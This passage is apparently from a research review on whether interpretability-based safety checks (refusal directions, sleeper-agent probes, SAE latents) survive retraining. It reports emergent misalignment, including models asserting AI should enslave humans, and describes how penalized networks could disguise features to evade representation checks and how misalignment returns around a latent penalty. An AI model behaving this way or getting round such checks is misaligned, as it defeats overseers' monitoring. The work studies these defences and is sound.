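Laubrock also swapped activations between versions of a model to see which positions affected the answers. The base version of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, could distinguish human-written textbook summaries from AI-written ones slightly better than chance (d′ = 0.43), but the supervised fine-tuned version could not (d′ = −0.04). Laubrock replaced the base version's activations halfway up the network with those of the fine-tuned version. Doing this at the summary's tokens left d′ at 0.43, while doing it at the question after the summary lowered d′ to −0.42. So at that depth, fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model used the information.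 In lower layers, the summary's activations carried part of the change in Apertus but not in OLMo 2, the other model in this test.

This affects how far Tsatsos's result extends. Those probes averaged the last eight tokens of the bare request, with no chat formatting after it, so they are more like Laubrock's probes on the text. A developer monitoring refusal would probably look at the end of the full chat prompt, just before the reply, where Laubrock's results give reason to expect more drift.

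### The refusal circuit depends on the training method

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third, ORPO, used pairs of answers, one better than the other. None of these methods trained the models against a reading of their internal states.

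In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO stayed closer to each other than either did to the reasoning method's, but the cosine between them still fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in Gemma's late layers, an increase in angle from about 37 to 44 degrees. These angles are only roughly comparable with Tsatsos's because the two studies scale activations differently.

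The components that most affected refusal also differed. Nguyen and colleagues measured each component's effect by swapping its activations between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal had the strongest effect. With reasoning added, an MLP block in layer 31 that promoted refusal had the strongest effect. After ORPO, the effect was spread across many MLP blocks.

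The models did not behave alike, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears that different mechanisms can produce one behaviour. On one set of harmful prompts, attacks succeeded against Llama 34 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7 per cent with reasoning and 1 per cent after ORPO. The training data also differed somewhat, with about 11,000 prompts for ORPO and 20,000 for the others. Nguyen and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so their results don't show how much two runs of the same method would have differed.

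Some of the variation is measurement noise. Resampling the prompts substantially changed the ranking of Gemma's components for supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39. The firmest finding is that the reasoning method produces a distinct refusal mechanism, since this appeared in all three models. A developer who adds safety reasoning to the next model's training data should therefore expect its refusal mechanism to change, even if no one has trained against a check.

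### Different seeds

Even when the method stays the same, the random seed that sets a model's starting weights can make a difference. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia language models distinguish the senses of a word like "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, they found two attention heads that link the noun to the word before it. Disabling these heads made the model worse at distinguishing the senses.

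Rivière and Trott then examined nine versions of this model trained from different seeds. In every version, attention from the noun to the modifier rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training. But the head with the strongest such attention was in layer 3 in roughly half the versions and in layer 4 in the rest. If the split is even, two versions chosen at random would have it in the same layer about half the time. A target defined as a head in layer 3 would therefore often fail, while one defined by the head's attention pattern would apply to all nine. Rivière and Trott measured only attention in these versions, so the head's causal role in each is an assumption.

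This is mild scatter in the terms used for pressure, with two favoured locations instead of one. If a penalty were applied to two models and the key head ended up in a different layer in each, the seed alone could explain the difference. Detecting an effect of the penalty on location would therefore take many runs with the penalty and many without.

Behaviour varies with the seed too. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of Pythia models trained from different seeds, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions diverged sharply across seeds, even as every model improved. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike, but those of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions of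 rare words could end further apart than they were before training.

The trend with size gives some support to the expectation that larger models converge, but Fehlauer and colleagues compared only outputs. Their result also complicates studies of mechanisms in very small models. If two seeds differ internally, they may also behave differently, so anyone claiming that they do the same thing by different mechanisms needs to check their outputs on the prompts in question.

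### Matching SAE latents

An additional problem with using an SAE latent as an alignment target is that the dictionary can change even if the model does not. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They matched two latents if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one partner in the other dictionary.

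About 70 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary for the same model, up to 131,072 latents. Fewer matched when the training text differed, with rates of 26 to 59 per cent between dictionaries of 16,384 latents. Peng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed learned different features.

These rates are well above chance. Two random directions in the smaller embedding model's 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.018, and matching by principal components, a standard set of directions computed from the same data, gave rates of at most 15 per cent. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, which is wider than any turn Tsatsos reported for the safety direction. A matched latent is therefore a good place to start looking in a new dictionary, but the developer still has to check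 what it responds to.

Peng and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries recover more of the features in the training text, starting with the most common, and they found that latents active on more texts were more likely to recur. If so, a latent for a rare type of dangerous request is less likely to reappear than one for food or music, so its absence from a successor's dictionary would be weak evidence that the successor lacks the feature. Training a second dictionary on the old model would show how often latents go missing when the model hasn't changed.

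The developer could also keep the old dictionary. Tsatsos describes a test from *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) that replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's approximation of them. In Mistral-7B, a dictionary from the base model preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01 per cent for a dictionary trained on the chat model. In an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, however, the base dictionary approximated the chat model's activations poorly. According to a later study Tsatsos also cites, latents from base models stay relevant in chat models but activate in different patterns. A cutoff on a latent's activation may therefore need resetting even when the dictionary transfers.

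### Models with different bases

A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Tsatsos reports that in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024), directions that detected the trigger worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals when the agents shared a base model, but not across base models. That fits the expectation that a copied vector should fail between separately pretrained models, which don't share coordinates. The result rules out reusing the raw vector across base models, but it leaves open whether those models represent the trigger in matching ways, because a fitted linear map might have translated the direction.

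Researchers can compare which components models rely on even if the models don't share a coordinate system. Nguyen and colleagues found that, after supervised fine-tuning on the same data, refusal depended most on one attention head in Llama, on many components with similar effects in Gemma, and mainly on MLP blocks in Qwen. The models also responded differently to steering. Adding the refusal direction at a strength of 10 reduced the fine-tuned Llama model's score on a knowledge test from 35.5 per cent to zero, while Gemma's score stayed between 53 and 55 per cent throughout the steering tests. Steering strengths aren't directly comparable across models because activations differ in scale, but Nguyen and colleagues take the contrast to mean that safety and general ability overlap more in Llama.

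None of this contradicts the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which is about how models arrange their representations of inputs overall, not which components they use to refuse requests.

Measures of overall similarity can miss differences in how models use what they represent, even between models with the same base. Laubrock compared the base and post-trained versions of models in three families, using a measure that, like Huh and colleagues', ignores rotations. The versions scored 0.97 or higher out of 1 at the tokens of the text, although the measure gives inflated scores when there are few texts. At the position where the answer forms, the median scores were 0.65 to 0.85. Comparing only how models with different bases represent a request could likewise show strong convergence between two models that refuse in different ways.

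## Image classifiers trained to differ from an earlier network

An experiment on image classifiers comes close to testing directly for scatter. In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as frogs and trucks, and penalized each new network for resembling earlier ones internally.

Developers often combine the predictions of several networks in an ensemble, but this helps less if the networks fail on the same images, as separately trained networks tend to do. Wald and colleagues hoped that training networks to differ internally would make their mistakes differ too.

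Wald and colleagues' 2023 workshop paper is old by the field's standards, and it used ResNet34, a network design from 2016. It is still worth studying because they penalized several networks separately and then compared them with each other.

### Two objectives that pull against each other

Wald and colleagues first train a network T in the ordinary way. They then train a second network, U, from random weights on the same images. At one chosen layer, a projection layer P tries to predict U's activations **z**ᵤ as weighted sums of T's activations **z**ₜ, so the prediction is **ẑ**ᵤ = P**z**ₜ. Training minimizes two objectives at once:

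- for U: CE + λ·S(**z**ᵤ, **ẑ**ᵤ)
- for P: −S(**z**ᵤ, **ẑ**ᵤ)

CE is the usual classification loss, and S measures how closely P's prediction matches U's activations. U therefore learns to classify images while becoming hard to predict from T. P acts as a probe that is refit throughout training, so it keeps getting better at predicting U. If U merely rotated or stretched T's activations, P could learn the new arrangement and the penalty would return.

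In the main experiments, S is explained variance. For each channel of the layer, which is one feature measured all over the image, it is

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²,

where z̄ is the channel's mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than the mean scores 0. Wald and colleagues average this over the channels, after squashing negative scores so that none falls below −1.

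They compare the finished networks with a different measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let A and B hold two networks' activations on the same images, with one row per neuron, one column per image and each neuron's mean subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖·‖BBᵀ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Another way to compute it is to make a table for each network of how similar its activations are for every pair of images, then take the cosine between the two tables. If both networks place two frogs close together and a frog far from a truck, CKA is high. The scale runs from 0 to 1. Rotating one network's activations leaves the score unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not.

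### Accuracy barely moved

Wald and colleagues penalized one layer at a time. The figures below are averages over repeated runs on the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set.

| Penalized layer | Accuracy of second network | Agreement on errors (Cohen's kappa) | Accuracy of the pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 52.0% | 95.4% |
| 1 | 94.4% | 45.6% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 45.5% | 95.5% |
| 8 | 94.4% | 45.4% | 95.6% |
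| 13 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 95.7% |

The second network lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. But applying the penalty to a middle layer made that layer and most of its neighbours almost fully dissimilar from their counterparts in the first network. Early and late layers were harder to change, the late ones because they must encode the ten categories.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two networks tend to fail on the same images, beyond what chance would produce given their accuracies. It is (c − e)/(1 − e), where c is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were independent. The kappas in the table imply that two ordinary networks, each making about 530 mistakes, share about 290 of them, compared with 28 expected by chance. With the penalty at layer 8, the number of shared mistakes falls to about 260.

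The penalty changed the network's behaviour slightly. With two ordinary networks, one is right and the other wrong on about 480 of the 10,000 images, and the penalty raises this to about 560.

### Why this looks like scatter

Wald and colleagues compared penalized networks from different sequences, each of which began with its own unpenalized network. Training had not pushed the penalized networks from different sequences away from each other. The unpenalized networks were very similar across sequences, so each penalty ruled out roughly the same features. If there had been one obvious second choice of features, the penalized networks should have ended up alike, which would count as relocation.

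The penalized networks ended up even less similar to each other than to the unpenalized networks they had been trained to differ from, as scatter predicts. CKA is a cosine, so a rough calculation shows why. Suppose each penalized network keeps a CKA of 0.3 with the ordinary solution, and the rest of its similarity table is unrelated to any other network's. Two penalized networks would then have a CKA of about 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, because they share only the little that each has kept of the ordinary solution. In the toy model, this corresponds to the case with many equally likely runners-up.

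Wald and colleagues also extended their sequences to five networks, penalizing each new network for resembling its predecessors as a group. The later networks differed less from the earlier ones. The researchers attributed this to how they combined the predecessors, since a new network had to differ from the group but not from each member. Another possibility is that easily learned alternatives were running out.

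Two features of the design affect how much of this applies to refusal. The penalty covered everything in a layer that could be linearly predicted from the old network, whereas a penalty on one refusal direction leaves the rest of the layer unconstrained. Each network also started from its own random weights. Models trained further from one base start with the same later layers, which is why Fel and colleagues expected relocation. The result is therefore most relevant to successors pretrained from scratch.

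### A low score can hide the same mechanism

The comparison across sequences used only linear CKA. If two penalized networks had learned the same new features but stretched them differently, CKA could be low even though a fitted linear map would match them well. Wald and colleagues did not report such a map between sequences.

A more serious problem, which also affects explained variance, is that networks can solve the same task with very different hidden activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every set of weights that solves a given task in networks with two linear layers, and proved that the hidden activations can take almost any arrangement. In one example, the activations for a set of items trace the shape of an elephant, and the network's answers are still correct. Part of this freedom comes from information the task doesn't need,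 which the first layer can mix into the hidden activations as long as the second layer cancels it.

A network could use the same trick to get around the penalty. Suppose the old network relies on a feature f and discards an irrelevant detail n, where f and n are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let the new network have one channel equal to f + 10n and another equal to 10n. The old network's f explains only 1 per cent of the variance in the first channel and none in the second, so the penalty almost vanishes. Yet the next layer can subtract the second channel from the first to recover f and use it as before. CKA would also be low, because n dominates both channels. If two networks added different details, they would look different from each other while sharing a mechanism.

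Nobody has checked whether Wald and colleagues' networks did this, but training can change CKA without changing much else. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022), a classifier's accuracy went from 85.9 to 85.4 per cent after it was trained to lower the CKA between its own layers. Davari and colleagues also shifted one network's activations for a whole class, in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA with the original activations fell towards zero, but the same linear classifier still classified over 90 per cent of both versions correctly.

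CKA can also miss differences that matter, as Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) showed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted the directions of least variance from the last layer of BERT, a language model. CKA did not show a difference larger than that between two random seeds until 97 per cent of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. CKA mostly reflects the few directions along which activations vary most, and a feature such as refusal may lie outside them. A high CKA between two models would therefore be poor evidence that a refusal target carries over from one to the other.

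The fall in kappa is some evidence that the mechanism changed, because a network that still used its old features in a disguised form would probably make much the same mistakes. But the behaviour changed too, so this is an imperfect case of one behaviour with two mechanisms. When Wald and colleagues used linear CKA as the penalty instead of explained variance, kappa at layers 3, 8 and 13 stayed between 48 and 51 per cent, so the networks' mistakes changed less.

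Examining the features that the dissimilar networks learn would help settle the matter, but Wald and colleagues left open what those features are. They also left open whether the networks can still be stitched, that is, whether a hybrid made from the lower layers of one network and the upper layers of another works.

The task was also easy. Harder tasks should have fewer solutions, so scatter may be less common on them. Wald and colleagues did find that a penalty could make chosen layers dissimilar in the deeper ResNet101 on a task with a hundred categories, but a language model does a far wider range of things.

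### Later work on images

Later experiments confirm that networks can differ greatly inside with little loss of accuracy. In *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024) trained five image classifiers together, with a penalty on the similarity of their internal representations, as measured by CKA. The ensemble was 96.2 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.3 per cent for an ordinary ensemble.

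*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest follow-up. Huang and colleagues change a trained network's weights in small steps, choosing directions that hardly affect its outputs. After each step, they train the network a little further to correct any drift. Its behaviour changes much less than with Wald and colleagues' method. They can also steer the steps towards a goal, such as a lower CKA with the original network. In vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, steering produced representations further from the original than those of independently trained models with different designs, and even those of untrained models.

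Huang and colleagues also studied how the mechanism changed in small recurrent networks that had to store three bits. The original networks stored each of the eight possible memories as a fixed point, a pattern of activations that stays the same when there is no input. After a long series of unsteered steps, the fixed points were gone. The activations instead drifted continuously within eight separate regions, with little effect on the output. The way the network stored the bits had changed, not just its similarity score, and it still solved the task more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

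However, networks that behaved alike on the original task did not always behave alike elsewhere. A network steered towards low CKA recovered less well when Huang and colleagues disturbed its activations. Another, steered towards different internal dynamics, gradually lost its memories during long delays. An alignment target could matter most in unusual conditions like these.

These results show that a trained network has many alternatives nearby, which scatter requires, but not that separate training runs under the same penalty would reach different ones. Without steering, the recurrent networks moved about as far from the original as independently trained networks are from each other, and they moved much further only under deliberate pressure.

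### Attempts with language models

The evidence from language models is more limited. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ensembles with a penalty on the CKA between their members. On images, probes fitted to these ensembles' features did better on unfamiliar data than probes fitted to ordinary ensembles' features. With small language models, Yunis tried many variants of the penalty, but none of the resulting ensembles predicted unfamiliar text better than an ordinary ensemble. Ensemble performance alone can't show whether the penalty failed to produce new features or produced new features that didn't help.

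*REEF* (2024), which proposes using CKA to detect whether one language model derives from another, describes an earlier attempt. To see whether a developer could evade the test, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-1.3B on a writing task while penalizing its CKA similarity to the original model. None of the penalty weights tested reduced the similarity. Training on the penalty alone did reduce it, but the model lost the ability to write and could answer any prompt by repeating the word "and".

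*REEF*'s experiment is too narrow to support its conclusion that evasion of this kind fails because a model's abilities depend on its representations. The penalty applied to the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token, and a model that has to keep giving the right answers can't change them much. Wald and colleagues found late layers similarly hard to change, while middle layers changed easily. A closer replication of their experiment would penalize a middle layer in several language models separately, then test whether the results match under a fitted linear map.

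## Blocking the features behind emergent misalignment

Researchers have put training pressure on the features behind emergent misalignment in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling users about the flaws. The model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans and by giving malicious advice. Training on bad medical, financial or legal advice can have the same effect.

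In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained a model to give bad financial advice while penalizing twenty SAE latents behind the wider misbehaviour. This worked well in short training runs, but in longer ones the misbehaviour came back even though the penalty stayed close to zero.

### What misaligned models share without a penalty

Several results suggest that models trained on different kinds of bad advice become misaligned in much the same way. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a direction from one misaligned model and found that ablating it in others, trained on different datasets, also made them behave better. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured how far bad training had shifted the activations of three Qwen2.5-14B models in a common direction. The models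 scored 0.90 on this index, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

The agreement extends to attention heads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how strongly transplanting the head's output into the original model pushed that model's activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. When they replaced the outputs of the top five heads in the finance copy with those from the original model, misaligned answers fell from 51 to 12.5 per cent. The same change in the medical copy reduced them only from 39 to 23 per cent.

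Haseeb and Tahir also transferred the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, the transferred outputs had 59 to 119 per cent of the effect of the copy's own, measured by how much the model preferred prewritten bad answers to good ones. So the heads have similar functions in each copy. However, these tests used only nine prompts, and all three training runs had the same optimizer seed, which may have made the copies more alike.

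The agreement is weaker when the training data look different. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine in Olmo-3.1-32B of 0.77 between the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. Format alone had a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as computer code and trained Qwen2.5-32B on it, the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from ordinary medical advice.

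The training method matters too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, moved the activations towards a misalignment direction and made 3.4 per cent of answers misaligned. Training all the weights moved the activations slightly away from that direction, and 0.3 per cent of answers were misaligned.

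A test for scatter in these models has to keep both the training data and the method fixed. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a difference between insecure code and medical advice for an effect of the penalty.

### Finding twenty latents that control the behaviour

Ustaomeroglu and Qu first used LoRA to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, with no penalty. They then compared this misaligned copy with the original model, using an SAE that splits the output of layer 20 (of 32) into about 131,000 latents. They searched for the latents behind the misalignment in three stages.

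**Activation shift.** They ran both models on 44 prompts designed to draw out misbehaviour, such as attempts to get round a model's safety training. For each latent k they computed

Δₖ = (mean activation in the misaligned copy) − (mean activation in the original),

and kept the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most. A fall can matter as much as a rise. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes latents in GPT-4o that become less active after training on bad advice, and uses steering to test whether they influence misalignment.

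**Induce-and-repair steering.** A latent's activation may shift merely as a by-product of training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore ran two tests on each latent. They steered the original model along the latent's direction to see whether it began to misbehave, and steered the misaligned copy the opposite way to see whether it improved. They reversed both signs for latents whose activation had fallen. The added vector was 0.7 times as long as a typical activation vector in the first test and 0.4 times in the second. They kept about 80 latents, half from each group.

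A steering strength that barely affects the model along one latent might make its answers incoherent along another. For each remaining latent, Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore tried a range of strengths and chose the strongest that left at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent. They scored the latent by adding the misalignment it induced in the original model to the misalignment it repaired in the copy. For example, a latent that raised misalignment from 0 to 10 per cent in the original and lowered it from 40 to 26 per cent in the copy would score 24 points. For their main set, they required some effect in both tests and then ranked by repair alone, which made little difference. They blocked the top twenty latents.

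The steering tests proved necessary. Penalizing twenty random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the twenty with the largest activation shifts reduced it only partly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from four other comparisons of aligned and misaligned models. Only a fifth of the latents they selected as promising could induce misalignment, and the size of a latent's shift did not predict whether it could.

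### A penalty that works in one direction

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then went back to the original model and trained it on the bad advice again, this time adding λC to the training loss. The penalty C is the average, over the tokens of the training answers, of

Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)².

Here zₖ is latent k's activation in the model under training, and zₖ⁰ is its activation in the original model on the same text. The first sum covers the blocked latents whose activations rose in the misaligned copy, and the second covers those whose activations fell.

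Suppose a latent from the first group has an activation of 0.2 in the original model. Raising it to 0.5 during training adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the penalty for that token, while lowering it to 0.1 adds nothing. Training can move each latent in the harmless direction without penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu shuffled the signs, so that the penalty applied to the wrong direction for some latents, the method worked much less well.

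Fixed cutoffs can fail when training shifts all of a model's scores. This design also avoids that problem, because it sets the limit for each latent at its activation in the original model on the same text. A developer therefore does not have to choose a number that may not suit the next training run.

### One pass through the data

After one pass through the training examples, Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 prompts not used to choose the latents. Two other language models graded the answers. Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. At λ = 10³, 21 per cent were misaligned, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as readily as without the penalty. At λ = 10⁵, only 2.8 per cent were misaligned, but 12 per cent were incoherent.

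Most of that incoherence seems to come from the layers after the block. The penalty's gradient reaches only layers 1 to 20, so it doesn't restrain how the later layers adapt to the bad advice. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, the penalty cut misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent, and incoherence stayed near its level without the penalty.

They also varied the number of blocked latents from one to twenty, and misalignment dropped sharply at around thirteen. Blocking only the three latents added between ten and thirteen did little, so the drop came from blocking enough latents together. An alignment target built on the single best latent would have missed most of the mechanism.

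After one epoch, blocking the features appears to have removed the emergent misalignment. The broad misbehaviour is mostly gone, and the model still shows the narrow behaviour rewarded in training.

### The same latents in other domains, but not in other base models

Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the twenty finance latents while training the same original model in six other domains, including bad health advice and code with security flaws. At λ = 13 × 10³, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent relative to training without the penalty. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by about 4 per cent in relative terms. Blocking latents found with health advice also reduced misalignment during financial training.

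Within one base model, then, the developer could reuse the same SAE, list of latents and rule for what counts as too much. The method's success on flawed code is a little surprising, since Li and colleagues found that code and advice gave nearly unrelated directions. However, the two studies used different models and datasets, and twenty latents can cover more than one direction.

For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a different SAE and had to repeat the whole search, because latent 5,000 in one SAE has no connection with latent 5,000 in another. The method again reduced misalignment substantially, so the procedure for finding the latents carried over to these models.

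Different models may also share the kinds of feature involved. Vetter and colleagues compared aligned and misaligned versions of four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In all four, training on bad advice raised latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and lowered latents for refusal, safety and the model's identity as an assistant. The researchers assigned these broad categories by hand from short descriptions of each latent. Most of the latents that shifted had no obvious connection with alignment.

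Latents with similar descriptions can also differ in how strongly they affect behaviour from one model to another. Steering along a single latent made 62 per cent of answers misaligned in Gemma 3 27B, while Llama and Qwen had the fewest latents that could induce misalignment. A target such as "no rise in jailbreak-persona latents" would make sense in each model, but a developer would still need to find the latents in each one and test how much they affect its behaviour.

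### Misalignment returns with longer training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. At λ = 3,000, about 32 per cent of answers were misaligned after two epochs. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout.

The low penalty does not quite prove that the twenty latents stayed inactive. Ustaomeroglu and Qu computed it on the financial answers in the training data, but the misalignment appeared on unrelated prompts. The model could in principle have learned to suppress the latents on the financial answers and not on those prompts.

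One plausible reason training rebuilds the behaviour is that general misalignment helps a model fit bad advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that models can learn a bad task narrowly, but that becoming generally misaligned is a more stable and efficient way to fit the same data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that combined better general behaviour with an equal or lower training loss. If this is right, blocking one mechanism for general misalignment leaves the incentive in place, and a longer run gives the model more time to learn another.

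Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return, which could all be partly true:

- **Dictionary drift.** Training changes what the SAE's latents stand for, so the penalty no longer acts on the features it was meant to block.
- **Uncovered directions.** Layer 20 can represent misalignment along directions outside the twenty latents, and the earlier layers learn to use them.
- **A later bypass.** Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't reach, learn to produce misalignment from activations that pass the check.

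They favour uncovered directions. The evidence against a later bypass is fairly good, but the evidence against dictionary drift is much weaker.

### Testing for a later bypass

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether the return of misalignment depends on changes in the later layers by freezing layers 21 to 32 and repeating the long training runs. Misalignment still came back, so changes in those layers are not necessary for it. Such changes might still contribute when the layers are free to train, as in the main experiment.

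Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used activation patching, which replaces some of a running model's activations with another model's. They inserted activations from the original model into the λ = 3,000 model after its misalignment had returned. When they replaced activations only at the prompt's tokens, patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. They call this evidence weak but consistent.

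A second patching test gave a much clearer result. Each time the model generated a token, the researchers replaced its activations at layer 20 with those the original model would have had on the same text. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2 per cent refusals. Despite their new weights, the later layers did not produce misalignment when they received the original model's activations at each new token.

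This places the source of the problem at layer 20 or earlier, but it doesn't identify the directions involved, because the patch replaced all 4,096 numbers at once. It would have erased a signal along uncovered directions, a signal carried by features that had drifted away from their old latents, or a faint signal that the later layers had learned to amplify. The freezing experiment is better evidence against a bypass, because it prevents the later layers from learning anything.

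### Has the dictionary drifted?

To test for drift, Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked how accurately the old SAE reconstructed layer 20's activations as training continued, and accuracy stayed high. They also cite earlier findings that SAE latents usually keep working when a developer turns a base model into a chat model.

Neither argument is strong. Reconstruction accuracy is an average over everything the layer represents. If the features relevant to misalignment account for 1 per cent of the variation in the activations, the SAE could stop capturing them entirely and still reconstruct the other 99 per cent as well as before. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that a latent keeps its meaning, because the model could start using an old direction for a new purpose. And the earlier findings concern ordinary training, in which no penalty on particular latents pushed the model away from them.

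Aneja, Mittal and colleagues provide some indirect support for stability in *Intrinsic Guardrails*. They found that the arrangement of personality traits such as evil and sycophancy in activation space changed little when narrow training corrupted a model. But a rotation would preserve that arrangement while making a fixed dictionary useless, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

Steering the returned model along the original twenty latents would be a more direct test. If those latents still controlled misalignment in that model, drift would be an unlikely explanation. For this comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the latents' scores from the first search instead of repeating the steering.

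### Evidence for uncovered directions

Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their three-stage search on the returned model and found a new set of twenty latents at layer 20. Their average score was 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. So the layer still contained directions that could control misalignment, though apparently less powerful ones. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since half of the score measures how much misalignment a latent repairs, and the returned model had somewhat less to repair.

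The new latents fit the uncovered-directions explanation well, but drift could also produce them. If a feature moved away from its old latent, the search would find it under a new one. The two explanations are hard to separate without testing what the old latents now do.

Finally, Ustaomeroglu and Qu combined the original latents with those from the model in which misalignment had returned, and blocked them all from the start. Misalignment was consistently lower throughout the longer runs. This doesn't directly confirm that misalignment had returned through the new latents, because the combined set was also larger, with 100 latents instead of 20. In their one-epoch experiments, the size of the set had mattered much more than where its latents came from.

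The comparison therefore shows that blocking more of layer 20 helps, as expected if the first set had left gaps. To show that these particular latents had carried the returning misalignment, the researchers would need a control with 100 latents chosen without looking at the returned model. If that control worked equally well, the second search would have helped only by increasing the number of blocked latents.

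When a model gets around the penalty by using other latents, adding those latents to the penalized set has drawbacks. Larger sets tended to reduce performance on the narrow task, and strong penalties on large sets could destabilize training. A developer who keeps adding latents until every alternative is blocked risks both problems.

### Nobody compared the replacement latents across seeds

If misalignment returned through new directions, the experiment does not show whether they were the same in every run (relocation) or differed between runs (scatter). Ustaomeroglu and Qu used several seeds to measure how often models misbehaved, but they searched for replacement latents in only one model whose misalignment had returned. Neither the main text nor the appendices report a comparison of replacements across seeds.

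The experiment would be fairly simple to extend. Every run starts from the same weights and can use the same SAE, so a given latent number refers to the same latent in each. A researcher could train ten models with different seeds under the same penalty until misalignment returns, then repeat the search in each. They would also need ten unpenalized models as a baseline.

Counting the latents that two searches share would be a start. If each search picked twenty latents at random from the same pool of 500, they would share 0.8 on average. An overlap of five would be well above chance, but if unpenalized models typically shared fifteen, it would still suggest that the penalized models have fewer mechanisms in common.

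Different lists don't necessarily mean different mechanisms, though. Ustaomeroglu and Qu built fifteen sets of latents in different ways and found that sets of equal size worked about equally well, so two searches could return different latents that affect the same underlying process. A better test would be to use one model's replacement latents to steer another model. Repairing the second model as well as its own replacements did would suggest relocation, while finding that each set worked only in the model it came from would suggest scatter.

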